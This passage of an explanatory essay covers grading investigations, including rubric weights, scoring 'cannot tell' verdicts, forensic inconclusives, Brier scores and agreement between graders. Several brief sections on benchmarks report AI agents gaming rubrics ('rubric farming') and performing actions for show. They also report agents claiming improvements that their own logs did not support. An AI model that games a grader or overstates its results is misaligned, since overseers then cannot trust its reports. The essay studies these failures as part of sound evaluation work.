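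"Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the panel. GPT-5.5 led by about four cases and had a vote on the panel, so its lead shows very little. This problem affects the process scores less, because a grader can check the required and prohibited steps without the reference verdict.

A company could build a similar panel for its own investigations, but the panel's agreement would be weaker evidence that a conclusion is correct. A hospital record usually contains the creatinine results that settle the question, whereas agreement among three models that a user is an intruder shows only that they interpret the log the same way.

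### SeekBench and grounded steps

CliniCARE-Bench checks the claims in the final report. Graders can also check the reasoning along the way. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with SeekBench, a benchmark for agents that answer factual questions by searching.

The grader breaks each reasoning step into factual claims and looks for a passage in the search results that directly supports each one. The step is grounded only if every claim has such a passage. In the login-page case, "The user says a client hired them, and asked for the page two days later" would be grounded if the log shows both claims, but "The client hired the user to test the bank's staff" would be ungrounded if the user never said what the client wanted.

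The Reasoning Quality Index is the share of grounded steps in each trace, averaged over all the traces:

$$\text{RQI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}G_{i,t},$$

where $N$ is the number of traces, $T_i$ is the number of reasoning steps in trace $i$, and $G_{i,t}$ is 1 if step $t$ is grounded and 0 if it isn't.

The best agent, an ordinary model with a few worked examples in its instructions, scored 0.27. It beat several agents that had extra training to find correct answers. One of those, Search-R1, gave better answers but scored only 0.08. All of the agents were small models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but they suggest that rewarding correct answers won't by itself produce well-supported reasoning.

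Steps in which the agents summarised evidence scored highest, and planning steps scored lowest, at below 0.2 for every agent. Part of that gap arises because a step that contains only a plan makes no factual claim, and the rules count it as ungrounded. "Next I should check whether the client exists" would score zero, even though a good investigator would think exactly that at that point. Anyone using the measure for investigations should exclude such steps or grade them on whether the plan could help distinguish between the explanations.

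An example from Shao and colleagues shows how hard the labelling can be. An agent had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It found a page saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, wondered which series the question meant, searched again and answered "Jack Dee". The researchers labelled this a correct answer from ungrounded reasoning. But the programme only moved to Channel 5 in 2011, when Paddy Doherty won, so the agent's doubt was justified and the answer key was wrong.

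### Do checklists reward form?

An agent that knows the rubric can write text that satisfies it. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this "rubric farming" in *Open-Endedness Bench*, and try to prevent it by counting only the results of actions the agent carried out as evidence for or against its claims. Software also checks that every passage the grader quotes appears in the trace. They applied the method to 119 research runs by AI agents and found that the logged results confirmed only 16% to 29% of the improvements the agents claimed.

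Agents can also take actions for show, such as opening every conversation and using none of them. One measure in *Open-Endedness Bench* therefore credits a check only if its result made something the agent had stated more or less likely. Searching the account for questions about the bank's fraud team would count, because either result changes the probability of an intruder, but rereading the request for the login page would not.

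The drawback is that the score depends on what the agent writes down. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78 out of 1 for grounding its beliefs in evidence but only 0.08 for its experiments. Shi and colleagues explain that a model whose record omits its reasoning scores low on the experiment measure. A company that sees a score like 0.08 should check its logging before blaming the agent.

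Graders can also be too formal. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 traces with perfect outcome scores and found at least one broken procedure in 48 of them (83%). Some of these agents did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the rules required, and the example given, 248 + 259 = 507, is correct. Skipping the calculator is a risk worth recording, but it is a much smaller fault than inventing a search, and simply counting violations gives both the same weight.

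### Original lines of inquiry

Whoever writes a rubric can't foresee every good idea. For example, an agent might notice that the bank publishes a list of systems that outside testers may probe, and compare it with the addresses in the user's scripts. That comparison could be the best evidence in the file, but the rubric above has no row for it.

A rubric can avoid much of the problem by describing what the agent should find out and leaving the method open. The comparison with the bank's list would then earn the 2 points for seeking evidence of the client outside the account, whereas it would earn none if the row said "search the company register".

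Shi and colleagues go further and use no task-specific checklist. Their method finds situations in the trace that call for a response, such as a result that contradicts the agent's idea, and calculates how often the agent responded well. If there are fewer than five such situations, that measure doesn't count towards the score. Scoring without a checklist leaves room for unexpected ideas, which seem to matter. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run. But a general method doesn't include steps specific to the task, so it wouldn't detect that an agent never thought to search for a bank's fraud team. A company could use a short checklist for the essential steps and the general method for everything else.

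Gritta and colleagues suggest examining any case where an agent gets the right answer but a low process score, because the agent may have found a new way to reach the answer. When nobody knows the right answer, a reviewer can instead look for low-scoring reports with unusually strong evidence.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

The weights given to different errors are partly a matter of judgement, and they can change the scores a great deal. In one of Gritta and colleagues' tests, agents had to add up the points that older drivers scored in a Formula One race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but added the numbers without the required tool, and scored 84 out of 100. With equal weights it would have scored 92. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the wrong drivers and got the wrong total, but scored 97. The weights penalised an unapproved method of addition far more than a mistake about the central facts. Gritta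 and colleagues chose to penalise misuse of tools more heavily than faulty reasoning, and they say the expert in each field should make that choice.

The login-page rubric has the same weakness. Suppose two agents take no prohibited steps, but one doesn't read the earlier conversations, and the other doesn't look for the client or explain its starting probability.

| Weights, in the order of the rubric | First agent | Second agent |
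|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Either agent can come out ahead depending on the weights, so a total score alone mostly reflects the grader's choice of weights. Some comparisons are less sensitive to the weights. When Tian and colleagues dropped efficiency from their scores and rescaled the remaining weights, the leading agent's advantage over the lowest-scoring one grew from 7.2% to 8.2%, and the order of the three agents stayed the same. Graders should test different weights before ranking investigators and treat a ranking that changes as a tie.

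Weights can also be based on how far each step could move the verdict, which is a better basis than taste. If intruders are 20 times as likely as other users to ask how to hide from a bank's fraud team, finding such a question in the earlier conversations would raise the probability of an intruder from 24% to about 86%, which justifies a high weight for reading those conversations. Changing the starting probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the 24% to 42%. That is also a large move, and it suggests that a weight of 1 for explaining the starting probability is too low.

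## When is "cannot tell" the right answer, and how should it be scored?

An investigator can do everything a rubric asks and still not know what the user intended. "Cannot tell" may then be the most accurate verdict. It is also an easy verdict for a careless investigator, because nothing discovered later can prove it wrong. A grader therefore has to ask why the investigator chose it.

### Missing evidence and ambiguous evidence

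CliniCARE-Bench let its agents return two kinds of indeterminate verdict, one for lack of data and one for medical ambiguity. Investigations of users also need both kinds.

In the login-page case, the investigator may not have asked the bank whether it hired a tester. The bank's answer is missing but obtainable, so the next step is to ask. Suppose the bank would confirm a contract for 80% of testers, 1% of intruders and no students. A confirmation would cut the probability of an intruder from 24% to under 1%, and a failure to confirm would raise it to about 54%. An investigator who writes "cannot tell" without asking has stopped too early. If only someone else can ask, the report should name the missing evidence and explain how each answer would change the verdict.

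But perhaps the bank refuses to discuss its contractors, and the investigator has already read every conversation and checked every linked account. If the evidence still fits both a tester and an intruder, rereading the log will only take time and expose a possibly innocent user to more scrutiny. The investigator should report the probabilities, explain that the obvious sources have run out, and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

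Forensic examiners face both situations. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reanalyses a 2011 fingerprint study in which examiners who reached no conclusion could report that the two prints had no overlapping area, or that they contained too little information. A fuller print from the suspect might solve the first problem, but detail missing from a smudged crime-scene print can't be recovered. Participants in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) complained that they didn't have the gun and so couldn't make more specimens for comparison.

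According to *Blind testing in firearms*, an examiner at Houston's crime laboratory who reaches no conclusion must explain why in the case record, and a second examiner then agrees or disagrees. A company could easily adopt the same rule.

### The dispute over "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. To measure how often examiners are wrong, researchers test them on pairs of known origin. Every pair came from either one gun or two, but examiners can give three answers, and forensic scientists disagree about how to score "inconclusive".

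How inconclusive decisions are scored can greatly change the error rate. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) tested 228 examiners. On 900 pairs from different guns, they made 5 wrong identifications, 572 correct eliminations and 323 inconclusive decisions. The error rate is 5/900 (0.6%) if inconclusives count as correct, 5/577 (0.9%) if they are excluded, and 328/900 (36%) if they count as errors. The table adds the fingerprint study and a bullet study, both from Luby and Kadane's reanalysis. All the figures are for pairs from different sources.

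| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Cartridge cases | Fingerprints | Bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Excluded | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Counted as an error | 36% | 21% | 58% |

The bullet figures leave out examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks alone. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid such eliminations unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model, so an "inconclusive" may reflect a laboratory's policy more than an examiner's doubt.

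Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that inconclusive decisions can be correct or incorrect. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, should determine which comparisons contain too little information for a conclusion. Answering "inconclusive" on any other comparison would be an error. Critics object that this can produce absurd results, because an examiner who correctly identified the gun would be scored as wrong if the panel thought the evidence insufficient.

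Arkes and Koehler replied in 2021 that "inconclusive" is a statement about the evidence, not the gun, so there is no truth to compare it with. They opposed scoring it as correct or incorrect.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found that examiners in some regions were notably more likely to answer "inconclusive" when the items came from different sources. In a question-and-answer article from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, they argued that examiners seem more willing to make an identification than an elimination when the evidence is equally strong. If so, an innocent suspect is less likely to get a clear answer than a guilty one, and an error rate that counts inconclusives as correct does not show this.

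In data from Guyll and colleagues, examiners answered "inconclusive" on 36% of pairs from different guns and 6.5% of pairs from the same gun, so an "inconclusive" answer favours different guns by about 5.5 to 1. Similarly, if a company found that its investigators wrote "cannot tell" mostly about harmless users, the phrase would be evidence that a user was harmless.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, offer the most useful approach to scoring inconclusive answers. They point out that a method that always returns "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero, the same as a method that is always right, though the first is worthless. They recommend publishing how often examiners answered "identification", "exclusion" and "inconclusive" for same-source and different-source samples, which makes the difference obvious.

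They also separate the accuracy of a method from whether an examiner followed it. They consider an inconclusive decision neither correct nor incorrect, but call it "appropriate" if the evidence did not meet the method's criteria for a conclusion and "inappropriate" if it did. A grader can apply this test to an investigation without knowing who the user was. But the company must first write down what evidence a verdict requires, because agreement among investigators afterwards doesn't show that any of them followed a sound rule.

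Luby and Kadane try to work out how much of the problem comes from the examiners. Suppose a quarter of all answers in a study are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the rest never did, the examiners explain the pattern. If all eight did so on the same one of four items, the item explains it. Real data lie in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate

$$r=\frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners}+\text{variance between items}}$$

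and count that share of the inconclusives as failures. After adjusting for the different items each examiner saw, they put *r* at 0.20 for fingerprints from different sources and 0.87 for bullets. The resulting failure rates are 4.2% and 50.7%.

Biedermann, in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, welcomes the analysis but objects that it implicitly treats some inconclusives as errors. The objection is sound. A high *r* shows that examiners have different thresholds, but the cautious ones may be those who judged the evidence properly. Biedermann would drop the three categories and have examiners report the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale.

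### Scoring a probability

An investigator who reports a 24% chance of an intruder has already said how uncertain the verdict is and doesn't need a separate "cannot tell". If the truth comes out, a grader can score the number with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B=(p-o)^2,$$

where *p* is the reported probability, and *o* is 1 if the user was an intruder and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

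Suppose the investigator's honest probability is *q*. The score they should expect from reporting *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The investigator can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honesty gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The table shows what happens when the honest figure is 24%.

| Reported chance of an intruder | Score if an intruder | Score if not | Expected score |
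|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| 24% | 0.578 | 0.058 | 0.182 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.394 |

Retreating to 50% costs the investigator something, and so does rounding down to "certainly harmless".

None of this produces a score while the outcome *o* is unknown. Calculating an expected score from the investigator's own probability *p* gives *p*(1 − *p*), which is best at 0% or 100% and so rewards false certainty. Using the grader's probability instead measures how far the investigator is from the grader, who may be wrong.

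A proper rule can still encourage honesty in advance if investigators know that some of their cases will be scored later. The company has to choose those cases at random or plant them. Suppose it learns the truth about half of intruders, because victims complain, but only a tenth of harmless users. Among the cases that get a score, the chance of an intruder is then

$$\frac{0.24\times0.5}{0.24\times0.5+0.76\times0.1}\approx 61\%,$$

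and an investigator who wanted a good average would report 61% instead of 24%.

A probability also doesn't show why the investigator is uncertain. Two investigators may both report 24% even though one has examined all the available evidence and the other never contacted the bank, so each still has to state the reason for the uncertainty in the report.

### When is 24% enough to act?

The earlier comparison of harms gives a general threshold for acting. With *C* again the harm of banning a harmless user and *H* the harm of leaving an intruder alone, a ban is better when the expected cost of doing nothing, *pH*, is greater than that of the ban, (1 − *p*)*C*. This rearranges to

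$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose one grader thinks a missed intruder is ten times as bad as a wrongful ban. The threshold for a ban is then 1/11, or about 9%, so this grader would ban the user at 24%. Another grader thinks a missed intruder is only twice as bad, which raises the threshold to 33%, so this grader would leave the account open. They can agree that the investigator gathered the right evidence and that 24% follows from it. If they give a single grade for the whole case, their disagreement about how bad each error is will look like a disagreement about the reasoning. It would be better for the company to set the relative weight of the two errors in a written policy, and for graders to grade separately whether the action followed from that policy.

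Each possible action has its own threshold. A police referral can harm an innocent person more than a ban can, so it needs a higher probability of guilt unless it would also prevent much more harm.

The threshold also shows when missing evidence is worth pursuing. The bank's answer would move the probability to under 1% or to about 54%. The first grader would drop the ban if the bank confirmed the contract, and the second would impose one if it didn't. If a wrongful ban counts as one unit of harm, asking first cuts the second grader's expected harm from 0.47 to about 0.20, though any harm an intruder does during the wait must be subtracted from that benefit. With a threshold of 60%, neither answer would lead to a ban, so there would be no reason to ask before deciding.

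### Penalising both hedging and overcommitment

Examiners seem to hedge more when they know they are being tested. Houston's laboratory slips mock cases into its ordinary work, and examiners sometimes recognise them. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports an analysis in which examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a test. The figure is uncertain, because only three of 11 examiners spotted the tests, other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal has opened an investigation. Even so, if inconclusives never count against examiners, they have an incentive to hedge, because they can avoid every error by always answering "inconclusive".

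Pressure to avoid answering "cannot tell" produces guesses. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the known gun. On the three difficult bullets, examiners wrongly reported a match 19% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about half the time. A professional committee later found that some examiners who made these errors had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed.

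For cases with known answers, a company can announce a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for "cannot tell" and −*k* for a wrong verdict. An investigator who is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must exceed *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, an investigator should name an explanation only if it is more than 75% likely. The tester, at 71%, falls just short. With *k* = 1, the threshold is 50% and the investigator should name the tester. Investigators need to know *k* beforehand, or they will each guess at a different threshold.

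Probability reports need a check on hedging too. If 10% of accounts belong to intruders, an investigator who writes "10%" every time without opening a log has an expected Brier score of 0.09. That looks better than the 0.182 expected in the login-page case, but only because that case is harder. The company should compare investigators on the same cases, and against the score for always reporting the average. If it worries more about false certainty, it can use the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that turns out to be true.

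When the truth is unknown, the grader has to rely on the file. An investigator who answers "cannot tell" should lose marks for not seeking available evidence that could have changed the decision. An investigator who reaches a verdict should lose marks for ignoring another explanation that the evidence still supports. A grader can see an investigator's habits only by comparing many files. If one investigator answers "cannot tell" on 60% of a shared set of cases and colleagues do so on 20%, the cases can't explain the gap, but the grader still has to read the files to learn whether that investigator is too cautious or the colleagues are too confident.

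## How far do graders agree, and how many are needed?

Two graders can apply the same rubric to the same file and give it different scores. If this happens often, an investigator's grade depends on who marked the work. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which independent graders give the same work the same score. Gwet explains in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2014) that graders are interchangeable when their agreement is high.

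### Why 90% agreement can be good or mediocre

The simplest measure is the percentage of investigations on which two graders agree. Suppose two graders sort the investigations in each sample below into sound and unsound. Each sample contains 100 investigations, and the graders agree on 90 of them.

| | Mostly sound sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "unsound" | 5 | 45 |
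| Only the first grader says "unsound" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader says "unsound" | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

In the mostly sound sample, each grader calls 90% of the files sound. If the graders assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of files and "unsound" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In the balanced sample, chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50%, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

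The difference is easier to see in the files that a grader calls unsound. In the mostly sound sample, the first grader calls 10 files unsound and the second agrees on 5 of them. In the balanced sample, the second agrees on 45 out of 50. The 90% figure doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to a company that uses grades to find bad investigations.

Kappas from samples with different shares of unsound files aren't comparable, so the lower kappa in the first sample doesn't show that its graders are worse. Suppose each grader is right about 95% of the time, on sound and unsound files alike, and they make their mistakes independently. They would produce the first column almost exactly if 5% of the files were unsound, and the second if half were.

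*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing the categories when planning a test of graders. That is good advice, but in everyday work unsound files may be rare, and a second grader could still disagree with half of the first grader's "unsound" labels. Some researchers also report an adjusted kappa, as *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study* does. With two categories it equals $2p_o-1$, which is 0.80 in both samples, so, like the percentage, it doesn't show the difference between them. Publishing the counts along with kappa is safest.

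### More graders and longer scales

Basic kappa compares two graders who use unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores fell on files at random:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, any kind of scale, missing scores and small samples (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). Hayes and Krippendorff (2021) propose it as the standard measure for these reasons. On a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), alpha can square the differences between scores, so that a gap between "good" and "excellent" counts as 1 and a gap between "poor" and "excellent" counts as 9. Alpha still has the problem of rare categories, though. In the mostly sound sample it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

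For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the files:

$$r=\frac{V_f}{V_f+V_g+V_e},$$

where $V_f$ is the variance between files, $V_g$ the variance due to some graders being harsher than others, and $V_e$ the remaining variance.

Suppose one grader gives three reports 10, 15 and 20 points, and a more generous colleague gives them 14, 19 and 24. The scores always differ by 4 points, so the ranking is the same and the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores harshness, is 1. The version for absolute agreement is 25/(25 + 8), or 0.76. If the pass mark is 16, only the second grader passes the middle report. Consistency is enough for ranking, but a cut-off requires absolute agreement, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains. Liljequist,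 Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them is a sign of systematic bias.

| Measure | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A quick check of yes-or-no items | High whenever nearly every file gets the same answer |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders and a few categories | Falls when one category is rare |
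| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders, ordered scales, missing scores | Depends on how heavily one counts each size of disagreement |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, and working out how many graders to average | Low when the files are all of similar quality |

### A test of the intelligence standards

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether graders could apply the tradecraft standards of ICD 203 consistently. They recruited 15 people through a mailing list at the University of Melbourne. Seven had a master's degree or doctorate in the humanities and the rest were doctoral students. All had marked essays before, but none had used the standards.

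The graders trained for two hours. They scored sample reports alone, agreed on scores in groups of three, and then discussed the remaining differences together until everyone accepted the same interpretation of the criteria. Each grader then scored the same 64 reports over four working days, under supervision and without conferring. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each containing all the information needed to solve it. The graders used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency with earlier judgements because there were none.

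A single grader's total score had an intraclass correlation of 0.366 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50). Nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores therefore came from the graders, even though they had just trained together. Most said they were "fairly" or "somewhat" confident in their assessments.

Much of the unreliability came from one criterion, on visual information. Without it, the reliability of three graders' average score rose from 0.608 to 0.759, about what six graders would have reached with the full rubric (0.768). Dropping the criterion lost nothing, because charts had little to do with good reasoning on these problems.

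The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on different standards move together. It averaged 0.61, which they describe as questionable, and rose to 0.71 when they left out the standards for visuals and accuracy. A report can describe its sources well and still argue badly, so a low alpha is not necessarily a fault, but it is another reason to be wary of adding the scores up.

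The graders' comments help explain why they disagreed. Some gave marks just for including a feature, such as headings that separated evidence from judgement, while others gave lower marks if the separation was poor. They found it hard to tell "fair" from "good". They also had no guidance on how much each standard should count, so each grader may have weighted the standards in their own way.

Professional evaluators might be more consistent because they have more practice. But the reports they evaluate are also harder to judge, since a real problem rarely comes with all the facts needed to solve it. Marcoci and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

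### What averaging gains

Averaging the scores of several graders cancels out some of their individual errors. Let $V_n$ be all the variance that comes from graders, so that $V_n = V_g + V_e$. If the graders' errors are independent, averaging $k$ of them leaves the variance between files unchanged and divides the rest by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

$$r_k=\frac{V_f}{V_f+V_n/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

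where $r$ is the reliability of one grader. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table compares its predictions, starting from 0.366, with the figures from the Melbourne experiment.

| Graders averaged | Measured reliability | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The match at 15 graders doesn't test the formula, because 0.366 and 0.897 come from the same 15 sets of scores and must satisfy the formula algebraically. The small shortfall for two and three graders probably arises because some pairs agree much better than others. For example, if single-grader reliability is 0.1 for one pair and 0.6 for another, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.75 for the pairs' average scores. The mean of those two values is 0.47, which is lower than the 0.52 the formula gives for the mean single-grader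 reliability of 0.35.

Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three graders. That is enough to separate the best reports from the worst, but the typical error in a three-grader average is still about 0.6 standard deviations ($\sqrt{1-0.608}$), which is too large for a close decision. The formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 7 graders, and 0.9 would take 16. Improving the rubric can take much less effort than adding graders. Dropping the visual criterion raises the reliability of three graders to 0.759, which implies about 0.51 for a single grader, so four graders are then enough to reach 0.8.

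### Doctors grading other doctors' care

For decades, hospitals have asked doctors to judge care by reading patients' records, and the doctors' agreement has been no better. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed reviews of 191 deaths by 22 British specialists and of 111 deaths by 13 American physicians. The reviewers estimated the probability that better care would have prevented each death. The reliability of a single review was about 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, it takes 12 independent reviews of the same death to reach a reliability of 0.8.

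Only a little of this disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others. In the British data, which used a five-point scale, differences between patients accounted for 27% of the variation in scores, and consistent differences in reviewers' harshness accounted for 14%. The other 58% came from reviewers being inconsistent or reacting differently to particular files, so adjusting for harshness would have left most of the disagreement.

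Noise also creates false alarms. About 9% of the individual British reviews rated a death as probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated noise, the figure was below 1% of deaths. Similarly, a company that reopened every case one grader marked as failing would reopen many sound ones.

In most such research, only a few reviewers read each file. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read the same 319 case summaries and decide whether medical care had caused the patient's bad outcome. One physician attributed the outcome to care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs was 0.26, and some pairs agreed less often than chance would predict. All 30 ruled out care as the cause in seven cases, but they never unanimously attributed an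 outcome to it. The physicians' experience, country and attitude to safety didn't explain the differences.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Kappa for a single review ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 on whether a death was preventable, and from 0.21 to 0.76 on adverse events. They calculated that with a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision about one case would need 8 to 17 reviews. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same numbers for target reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9.

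Process seems to be harder to grade than outcome. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 313 frail older people. Reliability was above 0.40 for five measures of how the patients fared, but for no measure of how staff managed their care, partly because the reviewers could hardly tell well-managed patients from badly managed ones. The researchers recommended putting more emphasis on outcomes, which doesn't help when the outcome is unknown. They also suggested using more structured assessments, adjusting for each reviewer's bias and averaging several scores, all of which still apply.

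The closest medical parallel to grading an investigation is the review of experts' reports on whether a person is fit to work. The expert gathers evidence and draws a conclusion about the person, and other doctors judge the report. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, agreement on the overall quality of the reasoning was 0.39. That is "fair" on the scale most often used for kappa but "poor" on the one Marcoci and colleagues used. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that Landis and Koch, who invented the more common scale, called its cut-offs arbitrary. Asking how many graders a given decision would need is more useful than labelling the level of agreement.

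### How to raise agreement

Narrower questions improve agreement the most. In nine English hospitals, 38 doctors, nurses and audit staff reviewed 692 patient records. They first gave each record an overall mark for quality, then checked the records against more than 30 specific criteria based on national guidelines. Within each profession, agreement on the overall mark was between 0.46 and 0.52. Agreement on the share of criteria met was 0.61 among audit staff, 0.74 among nurses and other clinical staff, and 0.88 among doctors. Members of different professions agreed poorly or not at all on the overall mark for the same record. A company that mixes lawyers, engineers and former police officers on a grading panel could have the same problem.

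The yes-or-no questions that Gritta and colleagues recommend can often replace a broad item. For example, the item "Was the starting probability of an intruder reasonable?" could become three questions: did the investigator state a starting probability, did they give a source for it, and did the source concern similar accounts? Only the last takes much judgement. The English researchers warn, however, that reviewers who use only a checklist may miss things that an overall review would catch, so it makes sense to keep one open question and have more people answer it.

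Graders also agree more when the standards are settled. *Profiling quality of care* found that reviews were more reliable for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, where doctors have strong evidence about the right treatment. This is another reason for a company to write down what evidence each verdict requires.

Discussion between graders is less useful than it looks. Thirteen American physicians reviewed 95 hospital records, first alone and then after discussing their differences in pairs. Discussion raised agreement on the quality of care from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs. Each pair had mostly settled on its own standard.

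This matters for ODNI's evaluators, who also settle their grades by discussion, because the final score may depend on which two people worked together. Discussion is still useful because it can reveal overlooked facts, but it is better to calibrate all the graders as one group, as in Melbourne, and to save each grader's independent score before any discussion. Even with training, a standard form and access to expert advice, the reviewers in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* reached only moderate agreement.

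To decide whether one file is sound, the company has to put several graders on that file. To compare investigators, it should usually spread the graders over more files. Suppose it has 30 gradings per investigator, and that luck in the choice of files and error in the grading each have a variance of 1. With three graders on each of 10 files, the variance of the investigator's average is 1/10 + 1/30, or 0.13. With one grader on each of 30 files, it is 1/30 + 1/30, or 0.07. The company must assign the graders at random, or one investigator could get all the harsh ones. A reliable comparison can still take many gradings. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate that telling hospitals apart reliably by their preventable deaths could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital.

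### When graders share an error

High agreement shows that graders would give the same score again, but the score can still be wrong. If every grader believes that professional testers never work at weekends, they will all mark down an investigator who rightly gave little weight to the weekend requests in the login-page case.

Averaging graders' scores doesn't remove an error they all make. Suppose the true quality of the files has a variance of 2, an error shared by all graders has a variance of 2, and each grader's own errors have a variance of 4. The intraclass correlation counts the shared error as a difference between files, so one grader's reliability appears to be (2 + 2)/(2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. The reliability of the average score from 12 graders appears to be 0.92, but true quality accounts for only 2/(2 + 2 + 4/12), or 46%, of the variation in that average. Adding more graders would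 push the reliability towards 1, but the share due to true quality could never exceed 50%.

Outcome bias is an error of this sort in reviews of hospital deaths, because every reviewer knows that the patient died. It affects all the reviewers, so comparing their judgments can't detect it. Caplan and colleagues showed that an experiment can detect it, using cases that were identical except for the injury. A company could similarly test whether presentation sways its graders by giving half of them a file with longer prose or a neater matrix, and the other half a plain version with the same evidence and reasoning.

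A company could also raise agreement by deleting every item its graders dispute. Removing the visual criterion did no harm because charts mattered little, but it would be a serious mistake to remove the question about the starting probability, since the verdict depends heavily on it. Graders would agree almost perfectly on whether a report has a timeline, but their answer would be nearly useless for judging the investigation.

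### When should a disagreement stand?

Some disagreement between graders is information about the case. Trainers for the American hospital reviews tried to eliminate differences that arose because a reviewer had misunderstood the form or missed something in the record, but not differences of opinion.

Graders of investigations can apply the same test. If three out of five say the investigator read all the earlier conversations and two say they didn't, one side is wrong, and the trace will usually show which. Splits like this are common even among good graders. If five graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will split three to two on about 8% of factual items.

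Even after all five graders have seen the same evidence about similar accounts, they may still disagree about whether the starting probability for an intruder should be 0.1 or 0.2. That choice moves the verdict from 24% to 42%, which is enough to change the decision at a company that bans users above 33%. Averaging the grades would hide this disagreement from the person who has to act, so the file should record both positions and the reasons for them.

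Forster and colleagues suggest a similar approach to medical reviews. They used a statistical model to estimate reviewers' accuracy from the pattern of their votes. By the model's estimates, a hospital could be 95% sure that the care was at fault only if all three members of a panel blamed it. If one dissents, the hospital can ask a fourth reviewer or accept that the case is uncertain.

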